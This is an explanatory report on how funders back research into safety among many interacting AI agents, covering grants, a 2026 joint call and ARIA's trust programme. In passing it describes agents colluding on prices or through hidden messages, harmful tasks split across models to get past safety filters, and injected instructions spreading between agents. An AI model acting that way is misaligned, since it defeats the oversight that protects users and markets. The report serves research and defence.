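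*Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* offered a funding opportunity for specialists in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The Cooperative AI Foundation wanted methods such as opponent shaping to work with more complex agents, including those built on language models. It did not expect to fund methods that require control over the design or training of every agent. It was most interested in methods that lead to high joint welfare if everyone adopts them, give no one a reason to abandon them unilaterally, and still work when some agents refuse to take part.

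The demand for general results is clearest in *Collusion*, where the Cooperative AI Foundation asked what makes it easier or harder for agents to cooperate against people's wishes. It was unlikely to fund a study that only correlated certain conditions with collusion in one setting. For example, a researcher might find that pricing agents in a simulated market keep prices high more often when they can exchange messages. That might be true in any market, or only in one with two sellers and a single product. The finding would be much more useful if it held across several markets and models, or if a theory explained why it should.

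This condition probably excluded many of the quickest experiments on language models. It also kept theory useful, because theory is one way to work out where else a result should hold.

### Grants that involve language models

The $450,000 grant to study language models went to Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington and Sergey Levine of Berkeley, for 2023 to 2025. They planned a benchmark, or standard test, to measure models' skills in conversation with people, including negotiation, deception, modelling other agents and moral reasoning. The Cooperative AI Foundation said the project would cover both capabilities and tendencies, so it was interested in the distinction before it made the two its top priorities. But a model may treat a human customer differently from another company's agent, so good results in conversations with people would not establish how models treat one another.

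The Foundation also awarded $347,424 to Chakraborty and Wellman and $293,574 to Max Kleiman-Weiner for projects that involve language models. Together with the grant to Jaques and Levine, these awards total about $1.09 million. Kleiman-Weiner had already helped create GovSim, the test in which language models manage a shared lake.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, Wellman said at the summer school that interacting agents are difficult to evaluate because each agent's environment includes all the others, which adapt to one another in complex ways. He recommended meta-game analysis, which treats each whole agent as one possible strategy. Researchers run the agents against one another, put the average scores in a table, and analyse the table as a game.

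The fishing table above is a small example. If every company deploys the copying agent, a company that switches to overfishing gets 14 instead of 30, so none has a reason to switch. If every company deploys the overfishing agent, a company that switches to copying gets 9 instead of 10, so this is also stable. It is not stable for every company to deploy an agent that always holds back, because a company could get 50 by switching to overfishing. The method suits language models because researchers can fill in the table by experiment, without knowing what rule each model follows.

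Taylor's grant for research on how models acquire goals such as spite fits the 2025 priorities closely. Taylor asked whether a model trained on many examples of spiteful behaviour would be more likely to acquire spite as a goal during later reinforcement learning. This is a question about causes, and a clear answer would give developers something to change. However, researchers could answer much of it without having two models interact.

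Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University received the first grant from the early-career track, worth SEK 639,830 (about £50,000). She set out to measure the capabilities that let an AI system coerce others and to model the risks at different levels of capability. The Foundation pointed out that some of these capabilities, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation. Its summaries of Taylor's and Hatz's projects refer to AI agents and systems in general and do not mention language models.

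Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard received $213,707 for a project on humanitarian negotiations that runs until 2027. Her team will use language models to extract information from negotiators' case files, and multi-agent reinforcement learning to suggest how to build coalitions over several rounds. They will test the method with ordinary users in invented scenarios and with frontline negotiators. The language models are a tool for reading documents, so the project should not count as a test of how they cooperate.

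The foundation also continued to fund work without language models. Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford received $500,000, more than any of the grants above. They study how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another, and hypothesize that these judgments depend on what the agent caused and what it seemed to intend. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University received $150,974 to develop agents that learn a new group's habits after a few encounters. He planned to test them in a version of the board game Diplomacy, partly to see whether exploitative players could take advantage of them.

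Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $134,175 for a 2023 contest in which small learning agents had to cooperate with partners they had never encountered. A year later, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ran a contest for agents based on language models, mainly to build a community of researchers in that area, according to the Foundation's *Concordia Contest*.

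### Why simple games can mislead

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's November 2025 essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli argued that testing language models on the prisoner's dilemma again was unlikely to be helpful. She was in effect warning against the simplest version of the research that the Foundation had been encouraging.

Simple games are easy to score, but their results are hard to apply elsewhere. In complicated scenarios, it is hard to tell whether a model is cooperative or just good at reasoning. Models also behave differently depending on how a researcher describes a game, even if the payoffs stay the same, and the famous games are probably in their training data. Some models change their behaviour when they can identify a scenario as a test.

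Tilli also worried about models that cooperate because they are bad at strategy. A model that can't find the gains from overfishing will look safe until a more competent successor finds them. Tewolde later found that newer models defect more than GPT-4o in one-shot dilemmas. This is consistent with Tilli's worry but doesn't confirm it, because the models differ in training as well as ability.

She proposed measuring the separate properties that make up cooperative behaviour. Researchers would need to learn how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and how much of that property a given agent has. Her example of the first task was a GovSim result in which agents managed shared resources more sustainably after considering what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Her example of the second was a set of questions that tests how well models reason about decisions. A workshop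 in 2025 helped produce her list of 27 properties, including spite, trustworthiness and the ability to persuade.

One property on the list is how much an agent discounts future rewards. In the repeated fishing game, the threat of permanent retaliation works only if each day counts at least half as much to the agent as the day before. If a test showed that an agent gave each day only 0.3 times the weight of the previous one, a researcher could use the theorem to predict that the threat would fail, without simulating the game. Researchers could also measure discounting with many different tasks, so that the wording of any one task matters less.

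A difficulty for this approach is that some failures appear only when particular agents meet, as in the emergency-vehicle experiment. Tilli accepted that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another, and she wanted to keep simulations to check predictions about particular combinations of agents. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the argument, includes properties that appear only in relation to other agents. This answers the objection in principle, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly as companies deploy more kinds of agent.

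Tilli also conceded that the propensities of present models come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, and that they probably reveal little about agents trained for other purposes. This is awkward for a funder that had made propensities a top priority. She proposed monitoring how these propensities change as agents become better at pursuing goals and harder to exploit. Researchers would need to repeat the same tests on several generations of models to detect a trend, but the Foundation's 2025 rules limited a project to two years.

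## The case for studying large populations of agents: the $10 million joint call of 2026

Most of the properties on Tilli's list describe a single agent. It is harder to work out what happens when thousands of agents with those properties interact. On 11 June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and CAIF, with support from Google.org, opened a joint call offering up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents that different principals build and deploy. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that such groups may suddenly develop new behaviours and capabilities, and that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure or monitor these changes.

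The $10 million is more than ten times what the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) awarded through its own call in 2024. CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the money into two tiers. Exploratory projects and pilot studies can receive up to $300,000, and more ambitious or collaborative projects can receive between $300,000 and $1 million. Projects last one to two years. Universities and nonprofits from any country can lead a project, but companies can take part only as partners. Schmidt Sciences manages the call. It normally funds its own long projects one year at a time, with later payments depending on progress.

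Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders promised decisions in autumn 2026. Schmidt Sciences' page for the call listed no awards on 5 September, and the funders had apparently announced none by early October. For now, the published rules are the only evidence of which research the funders will support.

### Why tests on pairs of agents can mislead

Hammond and colleagues warn that a small change in agents, or in how they connect, can transform the behaviour of a whole network. For example, suppose every agent in a large network reports its conclusions to ten others, and each of them believes a false report with probability *p*. One mistaken agent then misleads 10*p* others on average, and each of those misleads 10*p* more.

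If *p* is 8 per cent, each round of errors is 0.8 times the size of the last, and the mistake dies out after affecting 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. If *p* is 12 per cent, each round is 1.2 times the size of the last, and the twentieth round alone affects about 38 agents. An evaluator who tested the agents in pairs would find that one model accepted 8 per cent of false reports and another accepted 12 per cent, and might well treat them as equally safe.

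However, an evaluator who knew *p* and the number of connections could do this sum without a simulation. Simulations are more useful when *p* changes, for example if an agent believes a claim more readily after hearing it from three others. The case for studying populations is therefore strongest where nobody can calculate the group's behaviour from tests on its members.

Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion, mostly regardless of what the agents want.

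| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | A case they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed bargains | Agents that learn to manipulate financial markets |
| Network effects | A small change alters the whole group's behaviour | False and biased claims that spread between models |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour harmful traits | Language-model agents that fail to evolve cooperation |
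| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | The "flash crash" in American share prices in 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or commit themselves too rigidly | "Dead hand" systems for automatic retaliation |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine to produce new abilities or goals | Several safe models that together get round safeguards |
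| Multi-agent security | Interactions create new ways to attack | Attacks that spread from one agent to the next |

The case listed under emergent agency is the clearest challenge to testing models one at a time. Someone who wants help with a harmful task can split it into parts that look harmless and give them to different models. Each model's safety filter works as designed, but the person still gets the complete answer.

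These cases are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but they don't show how often the mechanisms will cause serious harm. Some, such as the flash crash, involved much simpler software than language models, and others come from small experiments. Hammond and colleagues accept that groups of advanced agents are still rare, and give this as one reason for the lack of research. They also recommend studying how well simulations match real deployments.

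### General intelligence from a network of specialists

The second paper behind the call, Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. AGI here means AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety methods assume instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system, which the developer can test before release.

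In one of its examples, four agents produce a financial report. The first divides up the work, the second finds market news and company filings, the third extracts the figures from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results. Together they can produce the report even if no single agent could.

Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to create such networks because the most capable models cost too much for most tasks. Cheap specialized agents would do the ordinary work and delegate tasks that require other skills to one another. Common communication standards make this easier, but if connecting agents were expensive, the network would stay sparse and any general intelligence would be delayed.

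The danger is that the network could become generally capable without anyone noticing. A better program for dividing tasks among existing agents could make the group much more capable without any change to the agents themselves. No developer would have tested the whole network, because nobody would have released it as a product. The paper suggests watching for groups that regularly solve tasks their members can't solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

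The argument depends partly on single systems remaining uneven. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could manage software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. By May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated the equivalent figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If single models continue to improve this quickly, one may become generally capable before any network does. That would weaken the argument from cost less, since specialists could still be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues add that people may also need to govern interactions between individual AGI systems.

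They propose making agents trade inside controlled markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, classifies agent markets by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily activity inside them can affect the outside world. Researchers could experiment safely in a sealed market. In a fully open market that arose spontaneously, agents would in effect be taking part in the ordinary economy.

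*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends four layers of defence: the market's rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation from outside. Four layers that each miss one dangerous event in ten would let through only one in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated, but one in ten if they always failed together. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the layers protect well only if their failures are largely unrelated. That may be hard to arrange, especially if the automated monitors and the agents they watch are copies of the same model.

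One proposed market rule would charge agents a higher fee for adding text to a shared database if it closely matches existing entries, because repetitive text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent could deposit money that it would lose if an independent overseer found the agent malicious or negligent. Automatic "circuit breakers" could slow or stop trading when activity rose abnormally fast.

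Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, which could let careless competitors undercut it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety certificates that allow certified agents to charge more, although they admit that risks are hard to estimate in advance. They also describe a "leakage problem". A market is useful because its agents can affect the outside world, but harm can escape through the same channels. People could check important actions, but a large or manipulative group of agents might overwhelm them.

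Both papers come from sponsors of the call, as does the third paper it cites as inspiration, ARIA's thesis on letting agents make secure contracts without intermediaries. Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier contributed to both the CAIF report and *Distributional AGI Safety*. The funders may well be right that this work deserves priority, but the three papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

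The papers also focus on different dangers. Hammond and colleagues emphasise conflict, the worry that probably led CAIF's original donor to fund the field. Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with abilities that emerge from a group of agents. The joint call covers credible commitments, disputes and threats, but none of its four research clusters is specifically about conflict.

### Four research clusters, with testbeds first

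The full agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, divides the research into four clusters. The questions below paraphrase some of its suggestions, and applicants could propose others that served the same aims.

| Cluster | Subject | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Controlled environments for studying agents | Can small, cheap models stand in for frontier agents in a simulation? |
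| The science of agent networks | How group behaviour arises and fails | Does a population's behaviour change abruptly as it grows? |
| Agent infrastructure | Identity, reputation, commitment and communication | How can a platform withdraw an agent's identity if the agent has been copied? |
| Oversight and control | Detecting and stopping harm in deployed populations | Can a monitor detect collusion when it sees only some of the messages? |

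Testbeds come first because the funders believe that researchers can't properly compare results in the other clusters without them. Suppose two teams each build a collusion detector and test it in a market of their own. The first detector catches 90 per cent of cases and the second 70 per cent. The first may be better, or the agents in its market may have been worse at hiding collusion. Running both detectors in the same market would show which works better there.

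The funders want environments where many frontier agents interact for long periods with realistic tools, memory and economic limits. These environments should allow researchers to repeat each other's tests, study dangerous group behaviour without letting it spread beyond the test, and identify the real-world conditions under which their conclusions would hold. Earlier work used simple games and simulated societies, which the funders consider useful but limited.

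Realism and scale are both expensive. Suppose each of 1,000 agents takes 100 steps per simulated day, at two cents a step. A day costs $2,000 and a 30-day month costs $60,000. Twenty repetitions, which a team might need to separate a real effect from chance, would cost $1.2 million, more than the largest grant. A smaller model trained to imitate the frontier model might cut the cost to $24,000, a fiftieth as much. But if the smaller model were worse at deception, for example, the behaviour the team wanted to study might not appear. The funders welcome research on this trade-off even from teams that don't build a testbed.

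The timetable makes it harder for the other clusters to benefit from the testbeds. All four clusters shared one deadline, and no project may last more than two years, so a team that starts work on oversight early in 2027 can't wait until late 2028 for another team's testbed. The funders encouraged partnerships between testbed builders and other teams, and invited applicants to request the environments they needed. That should help, but two successive calls would have fitted the argument better.

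Schmidt Sciences had already planned a shared platform. Its *AI Agents* describes a pilot programme for academic and nonprofit researchers who study how agents communicate and coordinate. The programme combines basic research with an open-source platform on which researchers can set difficult tasks for groups of agents with different training and abilities. The organisers want to observe how communication changes under pressure, including whether agents abandon the communication rules their designers gave them. They also expect to publish papers and other open research materials. The description lists no grantees, so the pilot's spending can't be classified.

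The pilot is about agents that must work together to succeed, which makes it better suited to studying miscoordination than conflict. Another goal of the programme is to produce more effective teams of agents. Under the joint call, a project that mainly made agents work better together would be ineligible unless it had a clear safety purpose.

### What the funders refused to pay for

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten exclusions. The funders say others already support some of these subjects, so an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean the funders think the work is unimportant.

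The first exclusion is single-agent safety, which includes aligning one agent, understanding how it works internally and protecting it from attack. A defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in material such as a web page, would therefore be ineligible, but a study of how one hijacked agent passes malicious instructions to others would qualify because the spread depends on the network.

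The call also excludes methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs. The network calculation above gives a reason, since the difference between 8 and 12 per cent matters only in a group. This rule would probably have excluded Taylor's study of spite, unless Taylor had added tests on a population. The call also excludes AI that helps people cooperate, so Doshi-Velez's work on humanitarian negotiations would probably have been ineligible too.

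The funders also exclude solutions that rely on somebody who governs every agent, since nobody does in a multi-principal setting. This comes close to ruling out some of the proposals in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which include a central registry and an emergency stop for the whole market. The exclusion would clearly cover an operator who could reprogram every trader. But a market operator controls the place where agents trade without controlling the agents, and the funders explicitly invite research on circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents act.

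The call excludes "purely conceptual, philosophical, or policy-oriented" work that has neither technical content nor a plausible route to technical use. A philosophical essay on whether a group of agents can bear responsibility would be ineligible, but a method based on the same idea for tracing harm through a chain of agents might qualify.

The exclusion of "toy systems" most affects theory and research on small learning agents. It covers proposals that don't study frontier agents under realistic conditions. The call's example is repeated matrix games, in which players choose from a table of payoffs over many rounds. Such work is eligible only if applicants have a "concrete and credible methodology" for extending it to populations of language-using agents with tools and lasting memory.

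This is stricter than the Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier guidance on evaluations. A team that trains small agents in a simple simulation now needs a method for extending its results to advanced agents, as well as a reason to expect the results to carry over.

The network calculation is a toy model, but it explains better than a complex simulation would why a small difference between agents can matter. Someone still has to test whether real agents pass on errors in the way the model assumes, and a funder can reasonably require a plan for doing so.

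I think the greater weakness is that the rules focus much more on realism than on how long results will last. The selection criteria include "generalizable insight", but the published rules, unlike CAIF's guidance for 2025, have no specific instruction for applicants to explain why findings about current frontier models should hold for their successors.

### Where theory remains eligible

The clearest opportunity for theorists is in the study of collective agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* asks for formal definitions of when a group of agents counts as an agent in its own right, with goals or abilities that nobody could predict by studying its members separately. The definitions must also lead to measurements researchers can make in realistic settings.

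The second requirement is difficult to meet. To find out which agents in a network of 20 act as a unit, a researcher might disturb every possible group and watch how it responds. There are 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 groups with at least two members, so even at one test a minute the work would take about two years. CAIF says that some existing definitions need an impractical number of observations and interventions, and that others rely on simplified descriptions that are hard to apply to real systems. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, co-wrote one of the two papers it cites as examples.

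A theorist could make progress by proving that a few well-chosen tests are enough under stated conditions. The funders say they are especially interested in combining theory with experiments, so the best version of this project would probably also try the tests on working agents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Strengthening Agent Infrastructure* accepts theoretical or experimental work on the safety of existing systems. It covers how agents could make credible commitments without an outside enforcer, for instance by delegating a decision to another agent whose code both sides can check, an idea from the literature on program games. The funders prefer to strengthen existing systems because a safer replacement will struggle to attract users once many companies use the same communication standard.

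Mechanism design is also eligible. This branch of economics studies how to write rules so that selfish participants produce good outcomes. For this call, the rules have to work for frontier agents in complex settings. Tewolde's contracts and mediators are an obvious starting point, but his experiments used simple social dilemmas, so a follow-up would need more realistic agents and tasks.

### How three invented proposals would fare

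The first proposal is to prove a theorem about bargaining. Suppose a seller's agent will accept no less than 40 for some data and a buyer's agent will pay no more than 60, but neither knows the other's limit. If the seller's agent bluffs and insists on 65, the sale fails and the two sides lose a joint gain of 20. The applicants want to show that such failures disappear if each agent can prove its true limit to a neutral program. The program would announce only whether a deal is possible and set the price halfway between the limits, which is 50 in this example.

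The theorem is technical and concerns agents with different principals, so the exclusions for conceptual work and single-principal solutions don't apply. But because it is about two abstract bargainers, it would probably still be rejected as a toy system. A promise to "explore applications" later wouldn't count as a concrete method for extending it.

The proposal would be much stronger if the applicants tied the theorem to a communication standard that agents already use, then had frontier agents negotiate many different sales under it. They would also have to deal with copying, because a seller could run two copies of its agent with different limits and present the proof from whichever one got the better price. The funders exclude standard solutions that ignore such problems, so solving this one might be the most valuable part of the project.

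In the second proposal, two chatbots play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, and the researchers record how often each one cooperates. This proposal fails almost every relevant test. It uses one of the repeated games the funders name, evaluates only two agents, and gives them no tools or realistic task. Using the newest models wouldn't help. The experiment's low cost and ease of comparison don't justify a grant either, because other people can easily run it without one.

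The researchers could keep the game as a quick measure of one property, such as how strongly an agent retaliates. They would then put agents with high and low scores into a realistic population and see whether the scores predicted how often disputes spread. That project would fit the second cluster, which covers how individual properties affect a whole system. Even if the scores predicted nothing, the result would be useful because other researchers would know not to rely on the game.

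The third proposal is for a simulated market in which 300 agents, built on models from several developers, represent 60 imaginary companies. The agents have payment accounts, online tools and memories of past deals, and they buy and sell translation and data-cleaning services for a simulated month. The study tests whether sellers keep prices high together more often when more of them run on the same model.

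This is close to what the funders describe, and it would fit both the first and second clusters. The researchers control every agent in their laboratory, but the exclusion applies to solutions that need such control. Rewriting every seller's instructions to lower prices would be ineligible, because no real market could do that to independent companies. Changing what the marketplace reveals about past prices would be acceptable.

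The application could still fail on quality. Reviewers would ask why they should trust prices from an invented market, and the researchers could answer by comparing their agents' behaviour with records from a real market. They would also need a budget for repeated runs with different proportions of each model, since a single month of high prices could be chance. If their main result were that the agents completed more sales, the funders would treat the project as capability research, even if the last chapter discussed safety.

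## The case for building trust and security between agents: ARIA, Foresight Institute and the AI Safety Fund

ARIA, one of the joint call's sponsors, had already started a much larger programme on just one of the call's four clusters, infrastructure for dealings between agents. The case for such infrastructure rests on the expectation that agents with different owners will trade and negotiate regardless of what researchers learn about their dispositions. If so, it makes sense to fund tools that make a deal safe even when the other agent is untrustworthy, much as card payments let a shopkeeper sell to customers without knowing much about their character.

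### Security against agents of any character

According to ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), agents can represent people well only if they know what their users want, are capable enough for the task, and can coordinate with agents whose goals differ from their own. ARIA funds work on coordination and leaves the other two to industry. It believes researchers can make progress on coordination "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

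That would avoid the problem Tilli conceded, that the propensities of present models may reveal little about later ones. A cryptographic proof rests on stated assumptions, usually about how much computation an attacker can use, and holds against any agent within those limits, whatever its propensities. The software that implements the proof is less dependable, because a more capable agent may find a mistake that earlier ones missed. Security work can therefore also become outdated, but because of changes in agents' capabilities rather than their propensities.

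ARIA also expects economic gains. People spend time and money finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing them, which rules out many small agreements. For example, a contract over two pence worth of pollution would cost more to draft than the pollution is worth, so a council either closes a street to vehicles or leaves residents to put up with the fumes. If contracts were cheap enough, a delivery van's agent could pay the residents' agents a small fee to enter. ARIA takes this example from Krier, who also contributed to the research behind the joint call. In another example from ARIA, a lender proves that it has deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision.

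Two technologies might make such contracts possible. Programmable cryptography lets people compute with encrypted data or prove that a computation was correct, but it is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware, which runs a program in a protected part of a chip, is already practical but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA suggests using secure hardware now where little is at stake, and cryptography where more is at stake and users can accept the delay.

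### A contract without an intermediary

Suppose a research team offers to pay a small clinic to report how many of its 2,000 patients developed a rash on a certain drug. If the team pays first, the clinic can keep the money and send nothing, and if the clinic answers first, the team can refuse to pay. Normally the two would rely on a court, or on a platform that holds the money. ARIA points out that sharing private data also takes custom legal agreements and specialist cryptography, which a large pharmaceutical company can afford but a clinic can't.

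ARIA divides an agent's work on such a contract into four stages. The details of this transaction are invented.

1. Each agent turns its user's wishes into a precise security policy. The clinic's doctor says only that patients must stay private, so the agent asks questions until it has firm rules. No record may leave the clinic, no count below ten may be disclosed because it might identify someone, and the price must be at least £300. The team's agent may pay up to £800 and needs proof that the count is correct.
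2. The agents negotiate a shared policy. They settle on one question, a price of £500 and a deadline of 24 hours. Each agent also has to resist messages designed to talk it out of its rules.
3. They choose or write a protocol that enforces the deal. The clinic has already published a fingerprint of its records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. The team puts £500 into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, where neither side can change it. The clinic encrypts the count, 46, so that only the team can read it, and submits it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. If the proof is valid, the program pays the clinic and the team reads the answer. If no valid proof arrives in time, the team gets its money back.
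4. Each agent reports to its user, with evidence the user can check. The clinic's agent shows that it disclosed one number, received £500 and released no records.

The clinic can't collect payment for a wrong count, and the team can't get the answer without paying. But the proof shows only that the count matches the records, so a clinic that invented its patients before publishing the fingerprint could still pass. ARIA funds separate research on authenticating sensor readings and physical processes, which addresses part of this problem. The team can also learn about a single patient by buying two counts that both obey the clinic's rules. If the second count leaves out that patient and the answer falls to 45, the team learns that the patient had a rash.

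The third stage requires the most skill from an agent. ARIA describes four levels of skill, from an assistant that advises a person to a researcher that invents new cryptography. A second-level agent could handle the clinic's deal by selecting and running a suitable protocol, if one already existed. A third-level agent would design its own protocol.

Some of this already works between two agents. In the interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says that he and his colleagues showed that language-model agents can devise useful contracts and enforce them by writing them as smart contracts. He says the resulting enforcement systems "cannot be undermined", which is too strong, because a smart contract executes any mistakes in its code. He next wants to have many agents design whole systems of cooperation together.

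### Where ARIA's £49.8 million goes

ARIA held a workshop in October 2025 and published the first version of its thesis in November. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on programme discovery lists the 14 short projects that ARIA then funded between December and February, including Marro's work, a hackathon and studies of trust in robots and molecules. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) opened on 10 February with a deadline of 24 March, and ARIA planned to complete the awards by 12 June. The programme has three tracks.

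| Track | Planned spending | Planned teams | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, a public competition between agents | About £10m to build and run it, and an initial £8m in prizes | A building partner, with entry open to anyone | Experiment |
| Tooling | £200,000 to £2m per project, for 3 to 12 months | 4 to 6 | Engineering |
| Fundamental research | £2m to £3m per research centre and £100,000 to £300,000 per smaller project, for 6 to 18 months | 3 centres and 4 to 12 smaller teams | Theory, with some work on physical security |

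If ARIA made the largest awards it planned, it would spend £18 million on the Arena, £12 million on tools and £12.6 million on research, leaving £7.2 million, presumably for later calls and other costs. The whole programme is worth about six times the $10 million joint call. One research centre would cost more than the Cooperative AI Foundation's seven grants for theory and small agents combined.

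ARIA's *Funded projects* names seven tooling teams, and the leaders of three of them had already run discovery projects.

| Tooling project | Leaders | Leader's earlier discovery project |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure | Martin Kleppmann, Cambridge, and Martin Pompéry, SINE Foundation | Verifiable supply-chain data |
| Project HAMMER | Davide Crapis, Multiscalar Intelligence | Adversarial games |
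| Agentic Security Reasoner | Tariq Elahi, Edinburgh | None |
| Manufacturing Grounding for Cyber-Physical Trust | Sebastian Pattinson and Douglas Brion, Matta | None |
| Dovetail, on automated protocol design | Samuele Marro, Institute for Decentralized AI | Automated mechanism design |
| ProtoSage and ProtoBench, on auditing cryptographic protocols | Peter Gilbert, RDI Foundation | None |
| Physical Watermarking, on certifying robots' behaviour | Amanda Prorok, Cambridge | None |

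The first cohort has only two theory teams. Their subjects include built-in confidentiality for AI systems, if it is possible, and "self-proving" models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA had planned for at least seven theory teams and no more than six tooling teams, so the programme has begun with more engineering and less theory than ARIA intended. ARIA now accepts applications continuously, reviews them every quarter, and is still offering money for three research centres.

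ARIA was open to theoretical work in *Scaling Trust* (2026). In a Q&A for applicants, it said it would not insist on near-term experiments in the research track because current AI research is already very empirical. But it has changed the kind of theory it wants. The first version of the programme's thesis made AI game theory a core part of the research agenda. The February 2026 version moved it to an appendix and added research on how agents could design and verify their own security protocols. Theorists in this programme are therefore more likely to be cryptographers than the game theorists the Cooperative AI Foundation first supported, although Marro's project includes some mechanism design.

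The Arena will provide most of the experiments. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) proposes scoring each agent on how well it completes tasks and how well it keeps to its security policy. ARIA wants both scores on the same graph because an agent that refuses every deal would leak nothing but be useless. Some entrants will compete as red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies. In one possible challenge, two agents earn points for finding the entries their private lists have in common, but lose points if either learns anything else. Cryptographers already have a method for this, and the challenge tests whether agents will find it without a hint.

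ARIA planned to launch the Arena in October 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* funding page now lists early 2027, with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design as the builders. ARIA intended to judge the tools largely by their performance in the Arena, so the delay matters: a six-month project that started in June 2026 would end before the competition opened. A competition's rankings also do not necessarily explain why one entrant did better than another, although ARIA has said it would welcome research on how the agents in the Arena behave as a group.

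Whether all this money counts as safety funding is debatable. ARIA told applicants that Scaling Trust "is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety would be at a disadvantage. Tools that stop agents from cheating or attacking one another are clearly relevant to multi-agent risks. But the £49.8 million also covers robot watermarks and manufacturing data, and if all of it were counted, it would be far larger than any other grant in this history.

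### Smaller grants from Foresight Institute and the AI Safety Fund

Foresight Institute funds smaller projects and puts more emphasis on preventing collusion. Its request for proposals names three areas of interest: detecting and preventing collusion or manipulation, agents that negotiate and enforce deals that benefit everyone, and AI that helps groups of people make decisions. The third would largely fall outside the joint call, which excludes AI that helps people cooperate.

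Foresight accepts applications year-round, with deadlines at the end of March, June, September and December, and aims to decide within eight weeks. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000. Foresight gives $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total but does not specify how much goes to multi-agent work. It prefers practical, testable systems to purely theoretical proposals.

Foresight Institute's grants so far are mostly for simulations and tests. Some support evaluations of whether AI agents collude through hidden messages and how they exploit one another in negotiations. Other projects detect collusion among small learning agents from limited observations of their actions, simulate conflict between several powerful AI systems, or develop safety benchmarks inspired by biology. The grantees include Chandler Smith of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Toby Pilditch of Oxford and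 Roland Pihlakas of Simplify. One project maintained software for workshops in which officials and others act out possible AI futures, which is useful but is not an experiment on interacting agents. None of these projects built anything like the clinic's contract, although the request specifically includes ways to make commitments credible and enforce agreements.

Two of the 11 grants that the AI Safety Fund announced in December 2025 were for multi-agent research. The 11 grants totaled more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* does not list individual amounts. The Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, began to close in 2025.

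One grant went to the Institute for Decentralized AI, where Marro works, for "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks". Spreading oversight among several monitors makes sense in a multi-principal setting, where no single overseer is likely to see every message. The other went to the University of Toronto to study how sanctions emerge among language-model agents and regulate their behaviour. The Toronto project is closer to the Cooperative AI Foundation's experiments than to ARIA's engineering. Both proposals came through the fund's calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, and the fund had not issued a call on multi-agent safety.

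### Competing with the protocols companies already use

The sponsors of the joint call prefer to strengthen existing systems because a safer system for contracts achieves little if companies don't adopt it. Public key infrastructure, which uses cryptography to tie a signature to a person's identity, is a discouraging precedent. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, it failed as a way of signing agreements because it was too complex for everyday use. The Association earns money from settling disputes, so it has some interest in what replaces signatures.

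Public keys now protect ordinary web traffic because browsers manage them for users, which makes the precedent less discouraging than it looks. If agents can also manage cryptography without users' involvement, its complexity will matter less than it did when people had to do the work.

ARIA also encourages adoption in several ways. It requires teams to release their software under open licences, and entrants who want prize money must publish their winning agents. The Arena will not impose a single communication protocol. ARIA suggests connecting cryptographic tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that many agents use to reach outside software, so some of its tools could add to existing systems without replacing them. ARIA plans to start funding adoption directly in mid-2027, for example by paying engineers to work inside companies that want to use the tools.

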